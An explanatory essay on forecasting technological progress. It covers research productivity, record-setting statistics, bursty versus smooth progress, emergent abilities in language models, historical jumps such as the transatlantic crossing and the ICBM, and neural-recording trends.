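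Shared targets, such as the one Moore's law gave chip makers, may also keep a trend steady. A company that falls behind the target has reason to spend more, while one that is ahead has less reason to hurry.

Rising effort is the best-measured reason, and for a forecaster the most worrying. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

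If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady percentage growth, and hiring more would speed it up. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers. The 18-fold rise depends on which spending is included. In the 2017 working paper, narrower and broader definitions covering the whole industry gave rises from 8-fold to 26-fold. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year on average, while research on them rose between 3-fold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and the definition.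 For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

Extending the trend in chip density assumes that research will keep growing. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If this pattern continues but companies stop expanding their research, the next doubling will still take two years, but the sixth will take almost four, and ten doublings will take 39 years instead of 20. A forecaster could not foresee this slowdown from the record of chip density alone, and the error formula would not allow for it unless the past data included similar freezes in research.

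### Replies to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the explanation. They followed the patents of American companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Companies whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. When the researchers controlled for patents, they found that companies' growth had fallen.

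*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk that draws on an earlier draft of the study, blames markets that no longer reward the most innovative companies. It reports that companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, counting patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. It gives the example of a new seed variety, which doesn't raise yields if farmers don't buy it.

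The reply is serious for crop yields and national income, which depend on how widely people adopt new technology, but weaker for chip density, which is a property of the chip itself. Patent counts also measure the number of inventions, not how much each one improves a metric. Whichever explanation is right, national productivity growth has not risen with research spending, so a forecaster who extends the growth trend still has to ask whether spending will keep rising.

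Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* accepts that ever more researchers have produced only constant growth, but argues that we should expect this by default. If economic growth rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930 would have raised growth from 2% a year to 50%. Someone at a conference objected that the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. The essay replies that people who bet against straight-line trends have a poor record, and that in 1970 the correct prediction of a million transistors on a chip by 1990 would have sounded absurd.

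That record is some evidence, but most of it comes from a period when countries could keep moving more people into research. It would be stronger evidence if trends had also continued when effort stopped growing. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee and others in which performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They infer that long-run improvement does not depend on effort. But patents are only a rough guide to effort, and Bloom and colleagues measured research spending directly.

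### What cost records leave out

Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because the technologies came from published studies of falling costs. Chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group make up a large part of the set. Removing the 13 technologies without clear improvement also required hindsight. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the 20 years on record, and a forecaster at the start of that period could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after randomly discarding half of the technologies, which suggests that no single product drove their findings but does not show that the method works for technologies that never entered the database.

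The formulas also assume that shocks follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, which makes very large steps almost impossible. With a volatility of 0.15, the chance that a cost falls to a quarter of its expected level in one year is about one in 10^20. Farmer and Lafond checked for this problem and found little sign of frequent extremes in the forecast errors. In their simulations, shocks with more frequent extremes mostly increased errors at short horizons and could not explain why real errors were too large at long ones.

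The hindcast is good evidence about ordinary variation over 5 to 20 years, but weak evidence about the chance of a large jump. Its 53 series contain about 1,000 yearly readings in total, so at the AI Impacts rate of 0.1% a year, one would expect only about one large jump among them. The 8,212 forecasts do not help, because they reuse the same readings many times.

Scientific frontiers also change less regularly than costs. The price of polyethylene changes a little every year, up or down, and each change helps the forecaster estimate drift and volatility. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts can stay the same for a decade and then rise sharply in a single year. Given five readings from the quiet decade, the formula would estimate zero drift and zero volatility, and so forecast no progress with zero expected error. Models that treat progress as separate steps avoid this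 mistake.

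## Evidence that records come in bursts

A forecaster who treats progress as separate steps has to predict the size and timing of the next step. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong, a 2005 study by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis charted 14 technologies in four markets and found steps separated by stretches of limited improvement, not a single S-curve. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), Sood and Tellis reported the same pattern for most of 36 technologies in seven markets. Gas-discharge lamps, which make light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for almost 20 years and lost the lead to arc lamps, which improved every few years. A substantial improvement then put gas-discharge lamps back in front.

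### Step And Wait

Sood and colleagues built a forecasting model called Step And Wait on this idea. For 25 technologies in six markets, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, such as lumens per watt for lamps and dots per square inch for printers. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

In the model, step sizes and waiting times each follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. Every technology has its own typical step and its own typical wait. A technology with only two or three steps on record gives a poor estimate of either, so the model also draws on the other technologies. If the forecaster knows nothing else about the market, the formula reduces to a weighted average:

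expected next step = weight × (average of the technology's own past steps) + (1 − weight) × (typical step across all technologies)

weight = n ÷ (n + c)

Here n is the number of steps so far and c is a constant estimated from all the data. If c were 4, a technology's own history would make up 20% of its forecast after one step and 80% after 16. The model forecasts waiting times the same way, with a separate constant. The fitted model estimated an average step of about 65% every 3.3 years for liquid-crystal monitors and about 12% every 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

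Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of data for each technology, 2005 to 2009, and compared the model's forecasts for those years with those of other methods. They started the other methods' curves from the last known value so that a wrong starting point would not make those forecasts worse. The error is the average gap between the natural logarithms of predicted and actual performance, and the table gives the median across technologies.

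| Method | Assumed path | Median error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | 27% |
| Gupta | Steps | 0.26 | 30% |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 32% |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 36% |
| Tobit II | Steps | 0.41 | 51% |
| Exponential | Constant percentage | 0.45 | 57% |

Step And Wait had less than half the error of the exponential curve. Most of this gain came from not extrapolating, since repeating the last known value would have achieved 0.21 of the 0.25 reduction in error. Assuming steps was not enough by itself to reduce the error much, because Tobit II also predicts steps and did almost as badly as the exponential.

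A flat forecast did well partly because the test was short. For 12 of the 25 technologies, the model's average wait was five years or longer, so there was a good chance of little change in the hidden years. Over 20 years, a flat forecast would miss several steps. The result is therefore consistent with the success of trend forecasts for product costs, which change a little almost every year.

Sood and colleagues then added facts about each technology, including its year of introduction and the number of rival technologies in its market. The error of Step And Wait fell to 0.13 and that of the exponential to 0.30. Newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits, while technologies with more rivals took smaller steps after longer waits. On a second measure, which divides each error by the technology's level of performance, Step And Wait with the added facts only tied with three of the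 smooth curves.

The model was the best method, or tied for best, on 10 of the 25 technologies. It did worse than the exponential on fibre optics, which improved about every two years, missing by a factor of 3.4 compared with 2.2. Even the best method missed by a factor of three on light-emitting diodes.

There is little evidence that a long plateau leads to a large step. Among the 25 technologies, those with longer waits tended to have smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32). After the researchers controlled for age, rivals and the other facts, longer past waits went with slightly larger steps.

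### How many records chance alone produces

A chart of the best result so far is a staircase even if nobody is getting any better. Suppose that each attempt in a field is a random draw from the same distribution, like a throw of a dart by a player who never improves. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains why the chance that the n-th draw sets a record is 1/n. Each of the n draws so far is equally likely to be the best, and the latest is one of them. *Extremes and Records* (2019) adds up these chances to get the expected number of records:

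1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

If attempts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of records is about 2.9 after ten attempts, 7.5 after 1,000 and 14.4 after a million. These numbers are the same for every continuous distribution, so a researcher can compare them with real data without knowing how performance varies.

Waits between records also grow longer. If someone sets a record at attempt t, the chance that it still stands at attempt m is t/m. A record set at attempt 100 has a 50% chance of still standing at attempt 200 and a 10% chance at attempt 1,000. Very long waits are common enough to make the average wait infinite, and Krug concludes that records of this kind are predictable only in hindsight.

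Krug also describes a model of steady improvement, which others first applied to athletics. The average performance rises by a fixed amount c with every attempt, and luck adds a random amount. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with width b, the chance of a record settles at

1 − e^(−c/b)

When c is a tenth of b, each attempt has about a 9.5% chance of setting a record. The frontier then stays flat for about ten attempts at a time, even though the field is improving at a constant rate. About one in 22,000 waits would last more than 100 attempts.

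So the staircase shape does not show whether progress comes in bursts. Evidence has to come from how long the waits between records are, how many records accumulate, and whether they cluster.

### Nine domains, 6.8 million attempts

Yin and Wang tested all of this on nine datasets, each containing scored attempts by many people at the same tasks.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, by family of materials | 33 | 38,576 |
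| Protein structures, by cluster of similar proteins | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on NP-hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 lap speeds, by circuit | 41 | 589,081 |
| Laboratory experiments in wheel building | 56 | 1,400 |

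The score for a superconductor is the temperature below which it superconducts. For a protein structure, it measures how well the model fits the experimental data. Nobody knows a fast exact method for NP-hard problems, so contestants keep finding better approximate solutions. Kaggle supplies 85% of the attempts, but Yin and Wang found the same three patterns in each of the nine domains, so the patterns are not just a product of one website.

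Waits between records were heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long waits were far more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. With a constant chance, about one wait in 22,000 would be more than ten times the average. In the data, waits ten times as long were only about 10 to 100 times as rare. As a result, most attempts fell within a few long stretches without a record. The typical time since the last record also grew in proportion to the total number of attempts, instead of shrinking to a negligible share of it.

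The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number of attempts. Researchers therefore set records more often than repeated random draws from a fixed distribution would, but less often than if each attempt had the same chance of beating the best so far.

Records also clustered. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the next one usually took. As a result, tasks in the same domain ended up with very different numbers of records. If records were independent, the variance of the number per task would be at most the average, but the observed variance grew roughly as the square of the average.

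Clustering is the hardest of the three patterns to interpret, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks in a domain are easy and half are hard, and that records in each task come at random but less often in the hard ones. If the tasks are pooled, long past waits will still tend to be followed by long future waits, since both come mostly from the hard tasks. Some of the clustering and some of the large variance may therefore come from mixing easy and hard tasks, not from one record leading to another.

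### Radical resets and small refinements

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which a solution consists of a very large number of components. Each component has a score between 0 and 1, and the performance of the whole is a weighted sum:

performance = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

An innovator can attempt a radical reset, which replaces every component with a new random draw, or an incremental refinement, which starts from the best existing solution and redraws one component. If the new version is better, the innovator keeps it and moves on to the next component. Otherwise the innovator redraws the same one.

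Refinements create the bursts. The first new version of a component has an even chance of beating the old one, because both are random draws. If it fails, the next version must beat both earlier draws and has a one-in-three chance, and the one after that has a one-in-four chance. Some components therefore improve at once, while others hold up the search for hundreds of attempts. After a success, the search moves to a new component, where the chance of another record is high again.

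After n attempts, with Q attempts since the last record, the chance that the next k attempts produce no record is approximately

n/(n + k) × Q/(Q + k)

The n/(n + k) term is the chance that no radical reset succeeds, and the Q/(Q + k) term is the chance that no refinement does. After 1,000 attempts at a task, the chance of another record within the next 20 is 51% if the last record came 20 attempts ago and 11% if it came 200 attempts ago.

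The same reasoning gives the number of records. The chance that a component resists q refinements in a row is 1/(q + 1). Adding up those chances over the first n attempts shows that an improvement takes about ln n attempts on average, so n attempts produce about n/ln n improvements. If p is the share of attempts that are refinements, the expected total grows as

p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

| Attempts | Independent random draws | Refinements only, n/ln n | Constant one-in-five chance |
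|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 22 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 145 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1,086 | 2,000 |

The model's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If only half of the attempts are refinements, the model gives about 76 records after 1,000 attempts, still ten times as many as independent draws would produce. The mix of radical and incremental work changes the total, but the total still grows roughly as n/ln n as long as some of the work is incremental.

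The total number of records is also hard to predict. By the model's variance formula, a typical task made up entirely of refinements would have about 38% more or fewer records than average after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 8% if records were independent and the average were the same. Short-term forecasts can use the clustering, but long-term forecasts of the total have to allow for wide differences between similar tasks.

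Yin and Wang count records but do not measure their size, so an improvement in the fifth decimal place counts as much as a doubling. This limits the use of their result in forecasting, which concerns the timing of records. A field's records could cluster heavily without a single jump in level.

### Open and closed contests

The model implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution, because more people can refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on the NP-hard programming contests. In the early contests all solutions were public from the start, but in later contests the organisers kept them secret for the first two days. They compared the secret phase with the same period of the fully open contests and with the open phase of the same contest. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records.

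There were only 19 contests, and the organisers did not assign them to the two formats at random, so other differences between early and late contests could explain part of the gap. The comparison within a single contest is more convincing. Records came faster after the solutions became public, although one would expect them to slow down because the easy improvements had already been made.

A related test used data-science contests where solutions stayed private, so only the current record holder could see the best solution and keep refining it. Record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for other contestants fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Yin and Wang expect a similar advantage for AI companies that keep their best models closed, but they tested for it only in contests.

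### Electronic components, year by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong picked the 29 capabilities in their yearly component data by hand. Of the 63 advances, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. Their threshold for an advance was a rise of about 26%. When they varied it from a 12% rise to a doubling, the one-year share stayed between 72% and 83%. At a 2.5-fold rise, only 18 advances remained, and all lasted one year.

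They also looked at 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the three-year improvement, measured on a log scale. If the gains had come evenly, it would have accounted for a third.

These figures rule out a steady, rapid climb, but rare, independent advances would produce similar figures. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found advances in 270 of 2,449 yearly readings, or 11%. If advances occurred at random at that rate, another would follow in the next year only 11% of the time, and about 89% of episodes would last one year. Among the 29 capabilities, more than 11% of episodes lasted longer than a year, which is weak evidence of clustering if their advances were about as rare as those in the wider sample.

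The 79.3% figure needs a similar adjustment. A three-year period enters the sample only if it starts with a large gain, which raises the first year's expected share of the total. If a component's yearly gains varied at random around an average of 12%, with many small gains and a few large ones (an exponential distribution of logarithmic gains), it would pass the 26% threshold in about 13% of years. The first year of each period would then supply about 60% of the three-year total, even if each year's gain were independent of the others. The observed 79.3% is above this fairer benchmark, but much closer to it than to an even one-third share.

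M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that showing that progress is really punctuated would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and rare events. They also warn that gaps in the catalogues can make several years of improvement look like a single step, and that they have not verified the release dates. Even so, some measures in their charts, such as the clock speed of memory chips, improved fairly gradually.

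### Trying to predict the next advance

A burst is less of a problem for a forecaster if something gives warning of it. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. Their basic model used the recent change in a capability's frontier, the recent change in its yearly 99th percentile, the time since its last advance, and its current level. A larger model added twenty market indicators, including the number of leading manufacturers, the growth in product listings, and recent advances in related components. To predict each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years.

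They scored the forecasts by AUC (area under the curve). To calculate it, they paired every capability that advanced with every one that did not, and found the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the one that advanced. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In 2009, for example, 4 of 80 capabilities advanced, which makes 304 pairs. The basic model ranked 54% of them correctly and the larger model 28%.

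Across the 19 years, the extra indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average, and they lowered it in 15 of those years. Without the two worst years, the average loss was 0.024. A more flexible machine-learning method gave almost the same result. The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a chance of between 20% and 30%, advances followed only 10.7% of the time.

The basic model also forecast poorly. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an advance and 0 for none, so lower is better. The basic model scored 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048. For these components, neither model beat a constant forecast of an 11% chance for every capability every year, which would have scored 0.0975. That 11% is the overall rate, known only in hindsight.

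Advances may still be predictable despite this failure. Some of the early training sets had only 55 readings for 24 predictors, so the larger model could easily fit noise. The data also lack prices, sales volumes and the cost of redesigning a product, any of which might show where companies are about to invest. In a small trial, a language model that estimated the chance of past advances in two types of chip did little better, with an AUC of 0.535 without the year and 0.605 with it. In a related experiment, an irrelevant change to a component's packaging changed the model's answer by about nine points.

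### Attempts and years

Yin and Wang found strong clustering when they counted attempts, but M'Hamdi and Jeong found only faint signs of it when they counted years. In the component data, the chance of an advance fell slightly with time since the last one, as expected if advances cluster. The researchers shuffled the dates of each capability's advances within eight-year blocks. This keeps slow changes in the overall rate but removes any link between one advance and the next. Declines as steep as the real one often appeared in the shuffled data.

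The two results don't contradict each other. A year of work on a component may contain hundreds of attempts, so a burst of twenty records can appear as one advance in a yearly chart. A growing field also sets records more often, even if none of its competitors is better than before. Krug recounts an attempt to explain the frequency of Olympic records by this growth alone. The researcher estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which gives a long-run chance of a record of only about 7% per Games in each event. Actual records were more frequent, so the athletes must have been improving as well.

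To get a date from Yin and Wang's model, a forecaster therefore also needs to forecast how many attempts a field will make each year. If a field has made 1,000 attempts and the last 200 set no record, the model gives an even chance of a new record within about the next 150 attempts. That is 15 years in a field that makes ten attempts a year and about nine months in one that makes 200.

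## How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Product costs tend to follow steady trends, while records in the fields that Yin and Wang studied come in bursts. Both patterns can hold in the same field, because many jumps can add up to a total that looks smooth, and gradual improvement in one quantity can cause a jump in another.

### Averaging many jumps

Suppose a component's performance jumps tenfold at random moments, once a decade on average. Each jump adds 2.3 to the natural logarithm of performance. In any decade, the chance of no jump is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. The logarithm therefore gains 2.3 per decade on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

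If progress is the average gain of 25 such components that jump independently, the expected gain is still 2.3, but good and bad luck largely cancel. The typical departure from 2.3 shrinks by a factor of five, the square root of 25, to 0.46. A forecast of tenfold progress is then typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, compared with a factor of ten for a single component. Together, the components jump about once every five months, and each jump raises the average by only 10%.

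This cancellation fails if the components share causes. If a shared tool or funding source gives every pair a correlation of 0.3, the typical departure is 1.3, and adding more components won't bring it much lower. The cancellation also fails if one component dominates. When one component makes up half the total, the typical departure is about 1.2.

Jumps do not average out when the whole works only as well as its worst part. That part is a bottleneck, and it limits the total however fast the others improve. If all 25 components start at the same level, the total stays flat until the last of them has jumped, which takes 38 years on average. The total then rises tenfold at once.

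Researchers can observe the separate jumps behind a smooth curve in small neural networks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, trained such networks on 500 puzzles. The task in each puzzle was to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. The researchers set the frequencies so that the most common puzzle made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. On each puzzle, the network's error stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and all but the earliest were too small to see in the total error, so the total fell smoothly.

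Jumps are less distinct in real language. Michaud and colleagues also examined a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Across the six smaller models, each doubling in size cut the average error by about 6%. For some words the error fell abruptly at one size, but for most it fell at several. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose errors changed together during training and found frequent breakthroughs under a smooth overall curve.

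### Growing effort

Progress that looks bursty when plotted against the number of attempts can look smooth when plotted against time. If attempts are independent random draws, the expected number of records grows with the logarithm of total attempts. So when total attempts grow by a constant percentage a year, records arrive at a steady average rate. A field whose total attempts double every five years would set a record about once every seven years for as long as the doubling continued.

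The size of the improvements can be steady too. If the results of attempts follow an exponential distribution, the expected best result also grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the number of attempts grows exponentially, the best result then rises by the same amount each year on average, even though nobody in the field is getting better.

Yang's 1975 attempt to explain Olympic records by a growing pool of athletes rested on the same idea, according to *Records in stochastic processes* (2012). If the number of attempts each year is a times the number in the year before, the chance that a year brings a new record settles at

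(a − 1) ÷ a

If the number of attempts grows 10% a year, the chance of a new record in a given year is 9.1%. If it doubles every year, the chance is 50%. If growth of 10% stops and attempts stay at their latest level, the chance falls to 8.3% in the next year and 4.5% in the eleventh. The trend would fade without a sudden break that a forecaster could notice.

Few fields match this model exactly. Yin and Wang found that records accumulate much faster than the logarithm of attempts, so exponential growth in attempts would make records arrive faster and faster in the fields they studied. The frontier would follow a steady trend only if the average improvement per record also shrank.

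### Successive S-curves

A frontier can also keep rising because a new approach takes over whenever an old one levels off. The table shows an invented field with three approaches. Each follows an S-curve with a ceiling ten times higher than the previous one's, and reaches half its ceiling ten years after the previous one did.

| Year | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C | Frontier | Steady growth of 26% a year |
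|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.03 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.8 | – | 9.8 | 16 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 0.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 18 | 98 | 158 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 982 | 982 | 1,581 |

The frontier alternately doubles and grows fivefold, and it stays within a factor of about 2.7 of the steady line. Over several decades on a logarithmic scale, it would look like a nearly straight line with slight waves.

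In year 20, a specialist in approach B would be right that B had almost reached its limit, but wrong to conclude that the field had too, since it improves fivefold in the next five years. Extrapolating the frontier would give a better forecast, but only because approach C already existed. C reaches only 18 in year 20, so it does not appear on a chart of the best results. Without C, the frontier would have stopped at 100. A forecaster therefore learns more from approaches that trail the leader but are growing faster than from another measurement of the frontier.

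Scores on AI benchmarks also level off, but there it is the test that reaches its limit. A weak model and a much weaker one both score 0% on a hard benchmark, and two excellent models both score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treated the score on each benchmark as an S-curve in one underlying capability and joined many benchmarks into a single long-run scale.

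### Crossing the Atlantic

In the table, each approach starts below its predecessor and then overtakes it, so the frontier gets steeper without a jump in level. The level can jump when a new approach enters the comparison only after it is already far ahead.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, although aircraft speed did not jump that year. Passenger liners had gradually raised the record from 1841 to 1909, with only one jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop transatlantic flight then averaged 106 knots by AI Impacts' figures, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years in aircraft speed between 1903 and 1976, and it came in 1956.

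By 1919, aircraft had enough range to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed the best liners reached in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft became much faster than ships before they had the range to cross, so the Atlantic speed record gained all of that progress in one day.

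The longest non-stop flight covered 279 metres in 1903, 234 kilometres in 1909 and about 1,700 kilometres in February 1914. The last two figures imply growth of about 60% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected the 3,040 kilometres that John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 to be possible in 1915. War broke out first, and the newspaper prize for the crossing, offered since 1913, was suspended. The forecast would have been four years early, but it would have correctly predicted a large jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings, because by 1909 the fastest aircraft were already about 60% faster than the fastest liners.

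The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because physics ties its range to its speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone. On a flat earth without air, a missile launched at the best angle travels

range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest transatlantic hop is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second and a speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. A slow missile would simply have fallen into the sea. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first such missile would have needed a ground speed below 2,314 knots to keep its jump under a century, and at that speed it would have flown less than 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 probably averaged about 10,000 knots, a jump of around 500 years. By Grace's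 estimate, it cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Grace argues that someone who followed rockets could plausibly have foreseen this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed at which a rocket becomes intercontinental. If rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, there would have been no jump. Both superpowers had spent years extending the range of captured German designs, according to the History channel's *Russia tests an intercontinental ballistic missile*.

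Nuclear weapons also depend on a threshold, the critical mass of material that sustains a chain reaction. No trend gave much warning of the bomb. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and Grace notes that by the time they understood a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. People can foresee a threshold when they can measure progress towards it.

### Tasks with many steps

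Thresholds also produce jumps when a task has many steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a ten-step task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

In the first column, the machine appears to go from good to very good, while in the last it appears useless and then suddenly works. The calculation assumes that no one corrects mistakes along the way, and checking between steps would make the rise less steep.

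### Emergent abilities in language models

The same arithmetic is at the centre of a dispute over language models. Several groups reported "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones, and some researchers took them as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric caused the jumps. A model writes a long number one token, or fragment of text, at a time. The chance of getting the whole number right is the chance of getting each token right, raised to the power of the number of tokens. If the chance for each token rises smoothly with the size of the model, the chance of getting the whole number right rises steeply.

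"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of exactly correct answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, so their scores of zero came partly from a test too short to detect rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss.

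Later work has limited the claim. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, that jump even under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions also improved sharply once a model's overall prediction error fell below a certain level. This held for both accuracy and the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

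Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer the most useful explanation for forecasters. At each model size, they trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random starting point. Most models of a given size either learned to add numbers longer than those in their training or clearly failed to, with few results in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. A chart with one run per size therefore jumps wherever a successful run follows a failed one, while the average over many runs is much smoother. The results still formed two clusters under a continuous measure of error, so a strict metric did not cause the split.

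The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a strict metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and a forecaster should check for that before treating a jump as a surprise. But a smooth average over many training runs is little help to a company that can afford only one run at its largest size, because the resulting model will either have the ability or lack it.

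### Which metric the decision depends on

A forecaster can choose between a smooth aggregate and a jumpy part by asking which one the decision depends on. An investor who owns a stake in all 25 components from the earlier example can plan on roughly tenfold progress in a decade. A manufacturer whose product needs one specific component has a 37% chance of seeing no improvement, so the smooth average would badly mislead it.

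When a decision depends on a threshold, it helps to forecast the underlying smooth quantity and use it to estimate when the threshold will be crossed. Suppose a machine makes mistakes on 20% of steps, and this rate halves every year. In two years the rate will be 5%, and ten-step tasks will succeed 60% of the time. If the forecast of the error rate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 78%, which is too wide a range for most plans. It is easier to predict when success will pass 90%. That date is a little over four years away, and the same factor of two moves it by only one year.

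## Neuroscience: recording and mapping neurons

Forecasters can chart two capabilities in neuroscience, recording and mapping. Recording is measured by the number of neurons, or nerve cells, whose activity researchers can follow at once in a living animal. Mapping means tracing neurons and their connections in preserved brain tissue, and is usually measured by cost per neuron. The number of neurons recorded at once has grown fairly steadily since the 1950s, while the cost of mapping may be about to fall abruptly. Forecasts of brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a whole brain, depend on both.

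### How fast recording has grown

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a fine electrode in the brain can pick up the spikes of nearby cells. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and charted how many neurons researchers had recorded at once. The number grew roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 years, according to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a web page where the Stevenson Lab keeps the data up to date, still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

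Other fits to similar data give shorter doubling times. The usual method fits a line to the logarithms of the neuron counts and weights every study equally. An analysis on the neuroscience blog xcorr instead used a Poisson model, which gives more weight to large counts and therefore to recent studies, and gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. A version that let the growth rate rise over time fitted better and put the latest doubling time at 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

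Researchers can also record neurons with light. In calcium imaging, they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The xcorr analysis gives a doubling time of a little under two years for imaging. This estimate is less reliable because the model did not converge until the analyst set one of its parameters by hand.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Going from recording 10,000 neurons at once to recording all of them takes a 7,000-fold increase, or 12.8 doublings.

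| Trend | Doubling time (years) | Years from 10,000 to 70 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, tracker's long-run rate | 7 | 89 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's reanalysis | 4.5–5.6 | 57–72 |
| Electrodes, latest rate if growth is accelerating | 3.5 | 45 |
| Imaging | 2 | 26 |

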